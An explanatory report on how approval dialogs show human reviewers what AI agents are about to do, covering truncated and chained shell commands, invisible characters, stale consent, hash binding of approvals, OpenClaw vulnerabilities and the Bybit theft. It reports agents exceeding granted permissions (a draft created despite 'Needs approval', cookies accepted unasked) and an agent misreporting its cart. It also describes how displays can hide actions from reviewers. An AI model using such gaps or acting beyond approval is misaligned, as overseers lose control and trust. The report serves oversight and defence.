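# How approval requests show people what an AI agent is about to do

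## What an approval request is and where it can mislead

An approval request is a dialog, prompt or card in which software asks a person to allow or refuse an action that an AI agent is about to take. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. It can use them to delete files, send messages and spend money, so the software stops before the riskier steps and waits for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them ask users to approve individual operations while the agent works.

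An approval request is only as good a safeguard as the information available to the reviewer, the person who answers it. The reviewer usually has only the screen to go by, and what it shows can differ from what happens in several ways.

### How a request comes about

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values the tool needs (its arguments). For an email, the arguments are the recipient, subject, body and attachments. For a file edit, they are the file's location and the new text. For a shell command, the argument is a single line of text that goes to the operating system. The software around the model, called the host program (developers often call it a harness), reads the tool call and can pause before carrying it out.

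*SemaClaw* (2026) describes that pause in a general-purpose personal agent. The host program halts at the tool call and sends the user the tool's name, the proposed arguments and a reason for the action. The user can approve the call, refuse it or change the arguments. The host program runs the call once the user approves it. If the user refuses, the model receives a denial message and can try another approach.

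Many calls never reach a person because rules in the host program sort them first. The host program in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) runs harmless commands, such as listing a folder, without approval, blocks a short list of destructive ones, and sends everything else to a person to approve. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose rules depend on where the agent writes. Edits inside the user's workflow and data folders go through without a request, while a write anywhere else in the home directory always triggers one. One reason is that a silent write to the agent's own configuration could change which actions need permission.

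Browser agents follow the same sequence, but their tool calls are harder to read. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the software reads the page, the model picks an action, and the software performs it, until the task is done. Many of these agents reduce the page to a numbered list of buttons and fields, so the tool call for a purchase may be just "click element 7". Nobody can judge a purchase from that, so the host program has to translate it into something a shopper would recognise, such as a seller, an item and a price.

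Designers treat how much the translation should contain as a matter of taste. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a one-sentence summary in plain language (an email to a named person with a report attached), a colour that shows how hard the action is to undo, buttons to approve, reject or modify, and a panel that opens to show the agent's reasons. Teaching slides from UT Austin set a stricter standard, under which a label like "Approve deployment" is not enough. In their example, an agent proposes to publish a make-up quiz for one student, and the request lists the course, the quiz, the student's number, the opening and closing times, a digital fingerprint of the questions, and the condition that no one has attempted the quiz yet.

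An approval involves four things that people often talk about as if they were one. The proposed action is the exact tool call with all its arguments. The display is what the screen shows of that action. The execution is what the host program runs after approval. The effects are everything that changes or leaves the machine as a result, including things not specified in the call. For example, when an agent orders printer ink, the proposed action is a click on a form's submit button, and the display is a card that reads "Buy ink, $30". The execution is the click itself, seconds or minutes later, on a page that may have changed. The effects are a charge, an order, and perhaps a monthly subscription because a box further up the page was ticked.

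### Four gaps

The display can differ from the proposed action. For example, the card for the printer ink might take the seller's name from a label on the web page while the form behind the button pays somebody else. Irshad and colleagues point out that current confirmations describe an action in words that the model wrote or the software copied from the page, and whoever controls the page can influence both. The form that the browser is about to submit determines the actual recipient and amount. The display can also differ from the action without an attacker, such as when the card cuts off a long email after the second line and hides the rest.

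The action that runs can differ from the one the reviewer approved. For example, a shopper approves a $40 payment, but a script on the page changes the total before the click registers. The effect can also change while the call stays the same. A manager approves a calendar invitation to "project team", a colleague adds an outside client to that list, and the invitation goes to the client too. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem "stale consent". Its tests used 1,377 valid proposals from language models, covering cases such as emails, refunds and database rows. When approval covered only the tool, the session or the arguments, 7.8% of the proposals ended in an unsafe effect broader than the one approved. The tests ran in controlled environments, some with tools that resolve names like "project team" only when the action runs, so the results show that the failure occurs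 but give little idea of how often it occurs in an office.

Approving an action can have effects beyond the action itself. Someone who lets an agent look up the weather may think they have approved only a visit to a website, but the agent may also click Accept on a cookie banner there without asking them. *Invisible Consent* reports experiments with mock websites and six language models of the 2025 generation. Without instructions about privacy, the agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they gave an explicit answer to the banner.

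Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shall We Approve?* that approval requests are much worse at showing the effects of shell commands than those of file edits. A request to edit a file includes the change itself, but a command often runs other code that the request doesn't show. Their example is `make clean && make`, a standard instruction to clear out a software project's temporary files and rebuild it. What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile. It may remove only the temporary files in one project folder but the source code and the entire record of past versions in another, and a reviewer who sees only the command sees the same text in both cases.

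Ordinary, harmless software produces the same gap. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 approval records with traces of what then ran, using six broad classes of effect, such as writing files or using the network. In 40 cases, the trace contained at least one class of effect that the record did not explicitly state. In one case, an approved installation of software packages also ran a follow-up script and wrote a file. In another, a lookup in a documentation tool contacted a remote server. Neither is alarming, and an experienced programmer would expect both, but a harmful installation script would have left the same approval record.

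Finally, a single step can look fine even when it completes a forbidden sequence. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file that it filled with raw invoice rows several steps earlier. The request looks fine because the tool, recipient and file name are all in order.

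Reading the card more closely helps with only some of these problems. A reviewer who suspects that a message is cut off can expand it, but careful reading won't reveal the contents of a Makefile that the card doesn't show, or changes to a guest list after approval.

### What makes a presentation faithful

An approval request is faithful when it lets the reviewer correctly tell what will run and what effects that will have, and marks as unknown anything the host program could not establish.

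Much of this definition comes from *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026), which adapts a long-standing requirement for digital signatures that the document on the screen be the one the user signs. Weng sets four conditions. A trusted component outside the agent must build the display from the real action and ignore the agent's description of it. The display must highlight the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords, and whether it permanently destroys something. The agent must be unable to draw over the display or answer for the user. Finally, only the displayed action may run under the user's consent.

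Weng concedes that the condition about security facts cannot hold in full, because no analyser can work out what every program will do. The fallback is to put an "uninspectable" label on whatever the analyser cannot classify. Without that label, a reviewer will naturally assume that the command does nothing beyond what the card lists. However, Weng's prototype put the label on 87.0% of 28,798 commands from a collection of normal usage. Labelling so many commands this way is honest, but it gives the reviewer almost nothing to base a decision on.

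Weng expressly leaves aside whether people understand a truthful display, but the question matters because an approval request can be correct in every line and still lead people to approve what they should refuse. Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to show reviewers everything. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each one of four designs of approval request, with 20 people per design. Each volunteer made twelve decisions, six of them on requests that broke a restriction the user had set. Reviewers approved 55.0% of these bad requests when they saw a short description of the action, and 43.3% when they saw the exact arguments. A third group saw the exact arguments, the user's original restriction and a full chronological log of every earlier step, and still approved 32.5%.

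Information helps a good deal, but people still approve about a third of the bad requests when every relevant fact is on the screen. The likely reason is that a log records events and leaves the reader to work out how they connect. One line records that the agent selected raw rows, a later line records that it wrote a file, and the request names the file, but no line shows that the file contains the rows. I would not rely on the exact percentages, because they come from volunteers judging invented scenarios in an exploratory analysis that was not preregistered. The volunteers also had nothing else to do for the twenty minutes, so reviewers with other work to do may miss more.

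The length of the record makes the problem worse. Wu and colleagues note that a full trace of a single command can run to tens of kilobytes, most of it irrelevant. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a browser agent that lists and summarises its steps as it works. Ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. The researchers had chosen tasks that the agent sometimes got wrong, so the error rate is not surprising, but participants missed important errors even though they could see the steps. Participants found the record wordy and repetitive.

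In the same study, an agent placing a food order logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. An agent's log of its own actions can be wrong however long it is, which is why Weng wants the display built from the action itself.

### What products did in 2026

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the most detailed picture of what users encountered that year. They surveyed 21 proposed systems, published between 2024 and 2026, that let individual users set what an agent may do. They found 30 candidates by starting from well-known papers and following the citations, then dropped nine that were out of scope. Of the remaining 21, eight had passed peer review, twelve were preprints and one was open-source software without a paper. Then, in late May and early June 2026, they tried out five commercial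 agents from two companies: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT in its normal chat mode, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

For each agent in the walkthrough, the researchers set up a clean environment with a fresh account, looked through the menus for permission settings, and granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder, if the agent offered any. They gave the agent tasks like drafting and sending an email, and repeated them under every available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permissions and checked whether the withdrawal had taken effect.

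Only three of the 21 research proposals rely on a person to judge actions as they come up, while four of the five company products did so at least some of the time. Twelve of the proposals try to spare users the work of specifying permissions. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users about every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. They worry that people who face so many prompts will stop considering them carefully. The only available figure does little to ease that worry. By Anthropic's own count, cited by Wu and colleagues, users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its requests.

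Products that avoided constant prompts usually relied on an automatic reviewer, a language model that decides in the user's place, and they told users little about it. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. They attribute it to a hidden automatic reviewer. The log fits that explanation, but they also rely on Claude's claim, when asked, that it had inferred permission from the prompt, and a chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence. An unsent draft does little harm, but the setting's name implies that Claude will ask first, and it did not.

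Codex handled the same feature more openly, with a visible switch for automatic review that was off by default, though the switch applied to all tools in a session at once. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers could not set any permissions for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without asking, although this needed permission in chat mode. Claude Cowork's request for permission to delete files included an incorrect warning about how long the permission would last. A user who later returned to the old session found the permission still in force, and the app offered no way to withdraw it short of uninstalling.

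These findings seem to conflict with a claim by Wang and colleagues, whose data end in April 2026, that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. The claim may still be true if read strictly, since fixed rules often operate alongside the automatic reviewers. That distinction makes no practical difference to someone who selected "Needs approval" and never saw a request.

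Michael and Roesner acknowledge several limits. All five products are closed, so the researchers could observe behaviour but had to guess at the mechanism. The products change quickly and do not always behave the same way twice. The sample of five agents from two companies is narrow, and one author did most of the sorting of the 21 proposals into categories. The walkthrough examined when an agent asks for approval and whether its settings hold. The largest limit for this report is that, apart from the warning in Claude Cowork, the walkthrough did not check whether the words on a request matched the action behind it.

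## Showing the exact command, message or file

Bug reports and code changes from 2025 and 2026 address some of what Michael and Roesner left open. In several products, approval requests described the proposed action accurately but incompletely. Developers, not attackers, had shortened long commands to fit on a card, so reviewers had to decide without seeing the rest. The missing text matters because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer bad requests when they saw the exact arguments.

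### Text cut to fit

The code editor Zed, which has a built-in agent, needed several attempts to show a whole command on the screen. In *agent: Improve action confirmation UX*, Leal, Mickley-Doyle and colleagues replaced a box of scrolling text with a card that showed the first line of a command, followed by a line count. They acknowledged that the count would probably be out of view by default but did not consider this a major blocker. The card also gained an "Always Allow" button, so a user who had seen only one line of one command could let every later command run without a request.

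In September 2025, Leal's *agent: Allow to see the whole command before running it* changed how Zed's approval card displayed commands, because users could not see the full text while Zed waited for their answer. A later pull request (a proposed change to a program's code), number 40570, addressed the same problem. *agent: Fix terminal command truncation in confirmation dialogs*, by Cárdenas, Leal and dino, describes how a multi-line command still appeared as its first line plus "- N more lines", which could hide a deletion or a command run with administrator rights. Their code shows that the earlier change was not enough because Zed was shortening the text before it reached the card, once when it built the command's title and again when it cut every title at the first line break.

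According to the description of pull request 40570, terminal commands now "always display in full", but the code in the same change shows only the first three lines and folds the rest behind a button with a label such as "47 more lines". This is still an improvement, since one click reveals the whole command. However, one of the new tests uses a four-line command whose last line stops a running server, and the card folds that line away even though it is marked "MUST be visible" in a note in the test. The tests don't catch this because they only check a helper function inside the test file, which returns the command unchanged, so they would pass whatever the card showed.

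Cárdenas and colleagues left other tools' titles cut at the first line, reasoning that those tools are less of a security concern. That is hard to accept for a tool that sends messages or changes customer records. According to the 14 January entry in Zed's *Releases* (2026), requests now show the parameters of the tool call, which partly remedies the problem.

The first line of a shell command can also be misleading. If it starts with a hash sign, it is usually a comment, which the shell ignores, so its text need not match what the command does. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), Claude Code began on 17 April to show the full text of multi-line commands that start with a comment in the transcript (the running record of the session), "closing a UI-spoofing vector".

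Some displays cut off even the first line of a command. *Chat Sidebar- Agent suggest command*, a complaint about version 1.5.1 of the code editor Cursor, says that commands used to wrap onto new lines but now stayed on one line and ran off the edge. The user could no longer read the whole web request that the agent wanted to send.

*Shell-approval toast must show the full command + args, not just 'powershell'* (kaleymer, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a desktop tool's approval notification showed only "powershell", the name of the Windows program for running commands and scripts. It left out the arguments, which contained the script. The buttons offered approval for 1 hour or 24 hours, and the user could not tell whether that covered this one script or anything PowerShell might run in that time. kaleymer ended up refusing everything, including legitimate work. The developers agreed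 that the complaint was valid, but closed it and refiled it under another of their programs, which now draws the notification. The refiled complaint was still open.

Some agents also present a whole plan for review, which can be much longer than a command. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a mode in which Google's command-line agent can read a project but not change it, and in which it proposes a strategy for the user to review.

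If the screen shows only part of a plan, people need a working way to open the rest. In *Plan Mode - "expand" links don't work*, a user of a December 2025 pre-release of Cursor could not open the hidden part of a long plan. The person who replied called this a known issue and suggested asking the agent to output the plan in the chat. The model then writes a new copy, which may differ from the plan the program has stored.

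### Joined commands and displaced commands

In a shell, `&&` between two commands on one line means "run the second if the first succeeds". In *Approval only showing start of command*, a user of OpenAI's Codex had private data on the computer and had set Codex to ask before going beyond its normal permissions. The user noticed that the requests seemed too simple for what the agent was doing. As a test, the user had the agent activate a Python environment and then, after an `&&`, print a sentence. The approval request showed only the activation command. After the user approved it, the sentence appeared in the output, so the second command had run, but even the expanded record of the run showed only the first.

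This is one person's undated report, but the test is clear. OpenAI's support service, answering through an AI agent, called the problem a "known limitation", which is weak evidence of how widespread it was. It also advised the user not to approve commands they could not fully see. Nobody can follow that advice here, because the visible half was a complete command and nothing on the screen showed that more followed.

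Users cannot always rely on reading a command after they approve it. *Agent command window doesn't expand until output occurs* reports a bug in Cursor 3.6.31 that the company confirmed. A running command's box stays collapsed to a single line until the command produces output, so the user cannot tell what is running.

Codex had earlier handled long commands differently. In September 2025, *tui: fix approval dialog for large commands* (Rose, 2025) moved the command out of the dialog and into the history, the record of the session that scrolls up the terminal. The dialog kept only instructions and sometimes a reason for the action. The history has room for a command of any length. But the reviewer has to read the command in one place and answer in another, and the start of a very long command may have scrolled out of sight by the time the question appears.

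Scrolling back does not always work. *Antigravity/Gemini CLI auto scroll* is a complaint that two of Google's command-line agents return the reader to the bottom of the screen after a few seconds. This happened while the agents were producing output, which an agent waiting for approval may not be doing. The complaint therefore shows a risk of layouts that require scrolling back, not a fault in Codex.

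Codex later put the command back in its approval request. A test screen in *fix: truncate long approval prefixes when rendering* shows a three-line Python command in full, directly above the choices to proceed or refuse. Another choice allows all future commands that start the same way, and the change shortened that choice's label when the shared beginning was long. The reviewer can then read the whole command but can't see where the shared beginning ends, so they can't tell how much the permission covers.

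### How much a short preview hides

Rose's change also limited the line that records the user's decision to 80 characters. This does little harm because the full command stays further up in the history. The same limit on the request itself would do more harm, since an 80-character preview of a 1,200-character command shows only 6.7% of it.

Suppose an approval request previews only the first 80 characters of a 1,200-character command, and the part worth refusing is 30 characters long, about the length of an instruction to delete a folder. That part can start at any of 1,171 positions, and it fits entirely within the preview at only 51 of them. If every position were equally likely, the preview would show all of it 4.4% of the time. In practice the odds are probably worse, because commands tend to start with routine setup, such as moving to a folder or activating an environment, and take consequential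 actions later.

Limits on lines behave no better. Zed's longest test command has 50 lines, of which the folded card shows three, or 6%.

### Characters that a screen does not draw

Two commands in an approval request can look the same but do different things, because some characters are invisible and others change the order in which the text around them appears. These characters also have ordinary uses. Persian spelling needs an invisible character to keep certain letters from joining, many emoji use another to hold their parts together, and a Hebrew file name inside an English command has to run from right to left.

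Tab characters and line breaks can make a file name unreadable, which leaves a reviewer unable to judge whether the agent should delete the file. Zed fixed a bug that made names containing these characters unreadable in its editor tabs, list of project files and file search.

The remedy is to print a visible mark, such as the character's code in brackets, for each character that is invisible or changes the order of the text. GitHub, which hosts code for many software projects, already shows a warning above files that contain such characters. Marking every one can make text harder to read, as in a Persian email with a mark in every second word. A reasonable compromise is to mark these characters in commands, file names and addresses, where they are seldom needed, and leave them unmarked in the body of a message, with a count of them and a button that shows the marks.

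Formatting can remove visible characters from a command. Many programs display text as Markdown, which uses asterisks around a word to put it in italics. In a shell, an asterisk stands for any run of characters, so `rm report*final*` deletes every file whose name fits the pattern. When the command is displayed as Markdown, the asterisks can disappear and leave "final" in italics, so it looks like a request to delete a single file called "reportfinal". Pull request 40570 removed this risk from Zed's command cards by displaying each line as a plain label instead of rendering it as Markdown.

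Researchers have shown that outside text, such as a web page the agent has read, can alter what an approval request displays. Host programs should therefore show any text they did not write as plain characters, without formatting, colours or working links. The reviewer loses some conveniences, such as clicking through to a page. Anthropic (2026) accepted that loss on 6 November, when Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor began to show certain links in the model's replies, including links to sign-in pages, as text with the address instead of opening them in the browser.

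### Laying out the whole action

Take a user who asks an agent to clear the temporary files from a folder of exported photographs. The agent proposes one line of 96 characters, and the host program shows the first 40:

```
Run this command?

  cd ~/photos/export && ls -la && find . -…

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Refuse]
```

This looks like someone moving to a folder, listing it and searching for something. The same request can be laid out with one command per line:

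```
Run this command?            Starts in: /home/ana

  1     cd ~/photos/export
  2  && ls -la
  3  && find . -name '*.tmp' -delete
  4  && rm -rf ../originals
  5  && echo done

5 commands, 96 characters. Nothing hidden.
No undrawn characters.

[Allow once]   [Refuse]
```

Line 3 does what the user asked. Line 4 deletes the folder of original photographs, which nobody asked for. The second card takes up more of the screen, and a reviewer still needs to know that `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it. The full text also doesn't show how many photographs the folder holds or whether a backup exists.

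When an approval card shows a chain of shell commands, it has to keep the operators between them, because they determine whether each command runs. A deletion after `&&` runs only if the earlier steps succeed, one after `||` runs only if the step before it fails, and one after a semicolon runs regardless. The host program also has to split the line into commands correctly. An `&&` inside quotation marks is ordinary text, and the rules differ between shells.

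Some products already split joined commands for other purposes. Zed's *tool permissions* explains that the editor does this to check each part against the user's rules, and lists more than ten supported shells. A program that can split a line for its rules can also show the user the separate parts. If it cannot split the line, it should show the original text and indicate that it could not separate the commands.

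Codex has been moving towards a more thorough method. *feat(core): plumb distinct approval ids for command approvals* (Lin, 2026) laid the groundwork for a modified shell that pauses before each program in a joined command starts, so one line can lead to several approval requests. This should be more reliable than splitting the text, because it deals with the programs that actually start. However, it interrupts people more often and shows them each request without the others. In the photograph example, a person can't tell from `rm -rf ../originals` alone which folder would be deleted. That depends on line 1, and the temporary files are already gone by the time this request appears. One card showing the whole sequence would help, even if the shell also stopped at each step.

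Long actions need a scrolling area, with the buttons fixed outside it. *UI Issue: AI Agent Command Approval Popup Alignment and Overflow*, on Google's developer forum, describes how, without this layout, long commands and long "always allow" options made the dialog grow until the Submit button moved out of reach. Buttons can also disappear at some font sizes, a problem Zed had to fix in a dialog for saving code changes.

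Fixed buttons make it easy to approve a request without scrolling, though. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic introduced a stricter rule for Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions. Users can no longer approve an action from that list if they cannot read it in full, including when the terminal window is too short to show it. At worst, they have to enlarge the window. The changelog entry covers only that list, but the rule would suit any request for an action that can delete or send something.

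If a card hides any text, it should show how much, because an ellipsis looks the same whether it replaces four characters or four thousand. The card should count both lines and characters, since a single line can hold thousands of characters. The count also needs a fixed place, separate from the text. Zed's first version put it at the end of the command, where the edge of the card could cut it off.

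An approval request for an email should show every address, every attachment and the whole body, including any quoted messages, which may contain things that a new recipient should not see. If the request shows only "To: Ana and 3 others", the person approving it can't see who the other three recipients are, and any of them could be a reason to refuse.

Files are the hardest to show because they can be long. An approval card usually shows an edit as a diff, which lists the lines added and removed, with a few unchanged lines around them for context. If the card collapses the diff after a few lines, it may show only the context, so it should hide unchanged lines first.

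Even that does not help when a file is a single very long line, as data files and compressed web scripts often are. Claude Code used to spread such a file over many screens. On 13 April 2026 Anthropic started cutting it short in the display and listed the change as an improvement. Few people would have read those screens, so the cut probably loses little. But the request should then give the file's size, say how much is hidden, and let people open the whole text before the agent writes it.

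## Making sure that what was approved is what runs

The host program runs a command after the approval card is shown, so what runs may differ from what was approved, even if the card showed the command in full. Cursor's approval card let users edit a command before approving it, but *Shell tool command edits are not respected* describes how, in a version from January 2026, a user corrected a command, approved it, and saw the original run. The reply on Cursor's forum called this a known issue. The only workaround was to refuse the command and ask the agent to propose the corrected one.

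The fault already existed in a June 2025 version. In *Terminal commands not changing when i clearly edit the terminal command*, a user of that version estimated that it affected 70–80% of edits. Someone who deletes a dangerous option from a command and then approves it may be worse off than someone who refuses, because approving runs the original command with the dangerous option still in it. A later update made the commands uneditable, so the fault could no longer occur.

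Binding prevents this kind of mismatch. It ties the approval to the action, so only the approved action can run, and the host program must ask again if anything in the action has changed.

### How binding works

The host program first records the proposed action, including the tool, all its arguments, the folder where it will run, the agent that asked, the session, and when the approval expires. The folder matters because `rm -rf build` deletes different files in different folders. Without the agent and session, a second agent could use a permission that the reviewer gave to the first. The record also needs a single-use number, or the agent could make an approved payment twice.

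The host program then uses a hash function such as SHA-256 to compute a fingerprint, a short string, from the record. Changing one character of the record produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two records with the same one. The host program builds the approval card from this record and stores the fingerprint with the reviewer's answer. Just before execution, it makes a record of the call it is about to run, computes that record's fingerprint and compares it with the stored one. If they match and the approval has not expired, the action runs. Otherwise the host program stops and asks for approval again.

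Suppose an agent that pays an office's bills asks to send a paper supplier 40 euros, and the reviewer approves. The agent then rereads the invoice, misreads the total, and sends a new call under the same approval number. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened:

```
                  Approved at 10:02     About to run at 10:04

Tool              send_payment          send_payment
Payee             Nord Paper            Nord Paper
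Account           ending 4410           ending 4410
Amount            40.00 EUR             400.00 EUR
Folder            /office/bills         /office/bills
Agent             billing               billing
Session           118                   118
Expires           10:12                 10:12
Request number    5521                  5521

Fingerprint       7c1e…a94b             e20f…61d3
```

A program that checked only the tool and the payee would send 400 euros. Here the fingerprints differ, so the host program holds the payment and sends a new request. That request should show the change at the top: "Amount changed from 40.00 to 400.00 EUR since you approved."

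The host program could also run its stored copy and ignore the later call. The supplier would then get the correct 40 euros, but nobody would learn that the agent had tried to send 400. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, combines the two methods. According to its *Exec approvals*, commands for a connected machine run from a stored plan, and the software rejects the call if the command, folder, agent or session has changed since the approval request.

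If the reviewer edits the command, the host program should make a new record from the edited text and tie the approval to that record. Had Cursor done this, the original command would have failed the comparison.

The fingerprint also has to cover exactly what will run, including details that the screen leaves out. OpenClaw once tied approvals to the text on the screen, which had spaces trimmed, but ran the untrimmed arguments. A program whose name ended in a space could therefore run in place of the one the reviewer saw, according to GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026). The record also has to keep the arguments separate. If they are joined into one line, a request to delete one file called "old photos" can look the same as a request to delete two files called "old" and "photos".

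### What OpenClaw added to its approvals

OpenClaw had a more serious fault in how it displayed commands that start a shell and pass it a line of text to run. Versions before 2026.3.11 showed the reviewer only that line. OSV's *CVE-2026-32971* (2026) rates the fault 7.3, or "high", because an attacker could hide a harmful program in the rest of the command.

A test in OpenClaw's repair, *fix(security): bind system.run approvals to exact argv text*, shows how the text a reviewer sees can differ from the full command. The text is `jq --version`, which prints a data tool's version number. The full command is `./env sh -c "jq --version"`. Although `env` is a standard program, `./env` refers to a file of that name in the current folder, which could do anything. A reviewer who saw only the text would think they were approving a version check.

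After the repair, the card shows the full command and puts the shorter line below it as a "Shell Preview". On the chat service Discord, the card also shows the request's ID number and when it expires. However, the code limits the command shown on that card to 1,000 characters, so an approval can still cover text the reviewer never saw.

Environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start, can also change what a command does. One of them, `GIT_EXTERNAL_DIFF`, names a program for the version-control tool Git to run when it compares files. An approved `git diff` can therefore start a program that appears nowhere in the command. According to OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2*, OpenClaw now blocks that variable and includes a hash of the environment in the binding. It also refuses to run a command whose binding is missing, where it previously used a looser check.

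Scripts cause a further difficulty because the command `python3 report.py` stays the same when someone rewrites `report.py`. OpenClaw tries to bind the approval to the script file as well, and denies the run if the file changes after approval. If it can't identify exactly one file to bind, it won't offer an approval for that command. This is probably stricter than most users would like, and it still misses changes in any other files the script loads.

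### Signatures and payments

The designers of digital signatures faced the same problem decades ago. A digital signature is a form of binding because it becomes invalid if anyone changes a single bit of the document, but it doesn't prove that the signer saw that document. The requirement that the signer must also see what they are signing became known as "what you see is what you sign", and Weng adapted it for agents.

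*Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* (Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues) calls the phrase "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong", since a signer never sees the bits, only one of their possible representations. For example, a document with a field that inserts today's date will show a different date tomorrow, although the bits and the signature stay the same. The calendar invitation that reached an outside client through "project team" had the same weakness, so the host program should put the individual addresses in the record.

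Some signing systems do not show the document at all. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* describes how people in Estonia sign documents online with their identity cards. The service provider supplies only a hash of the document, and the signer cannot check which document it represents, a practice known as blind signing. An approval card that showed only a hash of the agent's action would be just as useless to a reviewer.

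European payment law requires payment providers to show customers what they are approving and to tie the approval to those details. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 covers the codes with which customers confirm electronic payments. The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering at every stage. The regulation does not prescribe a technology, but its recitals mention one-time passwords and digital signatures among the options (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018).

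In the paper supplier example, a code for 40 euros would not authorise a payment of 400. This works well for payments because the amount and the payee are most of what a payer needs to check. Shell commands have no equally short list of things to check, so their binding has to cover every argument.

The rule for batches is looser, because a code for several payments only has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. If a payer approves 100 euros each for two suppliers, and someone changes this to 150 and 50, the total and the payees stay the same. The code alone would not reveal the change, though the separate duty to protect the amounts may prevent it. An agent that asks for approval of several actions at once should therefore tie each recipient to a particular amount or file.

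### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole cryptocurrency worth about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only after at least three people had signed. The signers believed they were approving a routine internal transfer.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the attack. The signers reviewed transactions on a website called Safe{Wallet} and signed them with a separate wallet. The attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe and altered the website's code. The site worked normally for other customers, but when a Bybit signer approved a transfer from the targeted wallet, the altered code did the following:

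1. It saved a copy of the intended transaction.
2. It replaced the destination, the instructions and the type of operation with the attackers' own.
3. It sent the altered transaction to be signed.
4. Once it had the signature, it put the intended transaction back, so that the next signer would see the routine transfer too.

The altered transaction made Bybit's wallet run the attackers' program as if it were part of the wallet. That program overwrote the address of the code that controlled the wallet. This gave the attackers control of the wallet, and they emptied it.

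Binding in the narrow sense worked, since the signatures were valid for the transaction that ran. But the website displayed one transaction and passed another to be signed, so a host program has to build the approval card and the fingerprint from the same record.

The signers had one more chance to notice the change, because a signing device may have its own screen. Rivas and colleagues did not know exactly what the signers' devices showed, so they reproduced both transactions in a browser wallet and displayed the altered one on a common hardware device. The contents were mostly long strings of letters and digits, and the two transactions were easy to confuse. The most important difference was the operation type, which was 1 instead of 0. Even that was not clearly suspicious, because Bybit had signed a similar type 1 transaction that January.

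An interviewee in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said that the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device. Even if that is true, checking probably would not have helped people who could not read the details. Rivas and colleagues also found that the signers had not checked carefully, and recommend that security plans assume people will sign blindly.

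A trustworthy display would have had to use a screen that the website could not alter, show the transaction that the device was about to sign, decode its instructions and explain their effect. Decoding alone could have misled the signers further, because the attackers had given their program's function the same name and format as the standard one for sending tokens, and had set the amount to zero. A simple translation would have been "Send 0 tokens". The signers needed a warning such as "Runs unknown code with full control of this wallet". A device could give that warning without working out what the code did, because the type of operation is enough to identify the danger.

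Rivas and colleagues also argue that Bybit's wallet could do far more than Bybit needed. A wallet limited to ordinary transfers could have displayed readable requests and would have had no way to run outside code. Similarly, an agent's tool that can only pay invoices produces requests that an office manager can check, while a payment made through a general-purpose shell command is much harder to read.

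### Readable signing

Developers of Ethereum, the blockchain that held the stolen funds, had already tried to make what people sign readable. *EIP 712*, by Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, defines a way to sign named fields, such as a recipient and an amount, instead of an unlabelled string of bytes. A wallet can then show the fields to the signer. The standard also specifies how to compute a fingerprint of the fields, because mistakes in that step can make a signature insecure.

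This was not enough for Bybit's transaction, which contained another set of instructions in a field called "data". Rivas and colleagues explain that a wallet needs an indication that the field contains instructions before it can decode them, and EIP-712 provides no way to include one.

Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, propose a further standard, still a draft, in which a separate file gives the wallet instructions for describing a transaction. For a token transfer, the file supplies the label "Send" and the rules for converting a raw number into an amount of a particular currency. Each file lists the programs it applies to, and the wallet must check that list first. A "Send" label for a genuine token would therefore not apply to the attackers' program, even though their function had the right name. However, Bybit's signers needed a wallet that could describe instructions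 within instructions, and Castillo and colleagues expect support for these to be limited at first, especially on hardware devices.

In May 2026, wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched the standard with a public registry for these files. Anyone can submit a description, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet has its own set of trusted reviewers (Bruikman, 2026, *Clear Signing*). The signer can then read the request but has to trust whoever wrote and checked the description.

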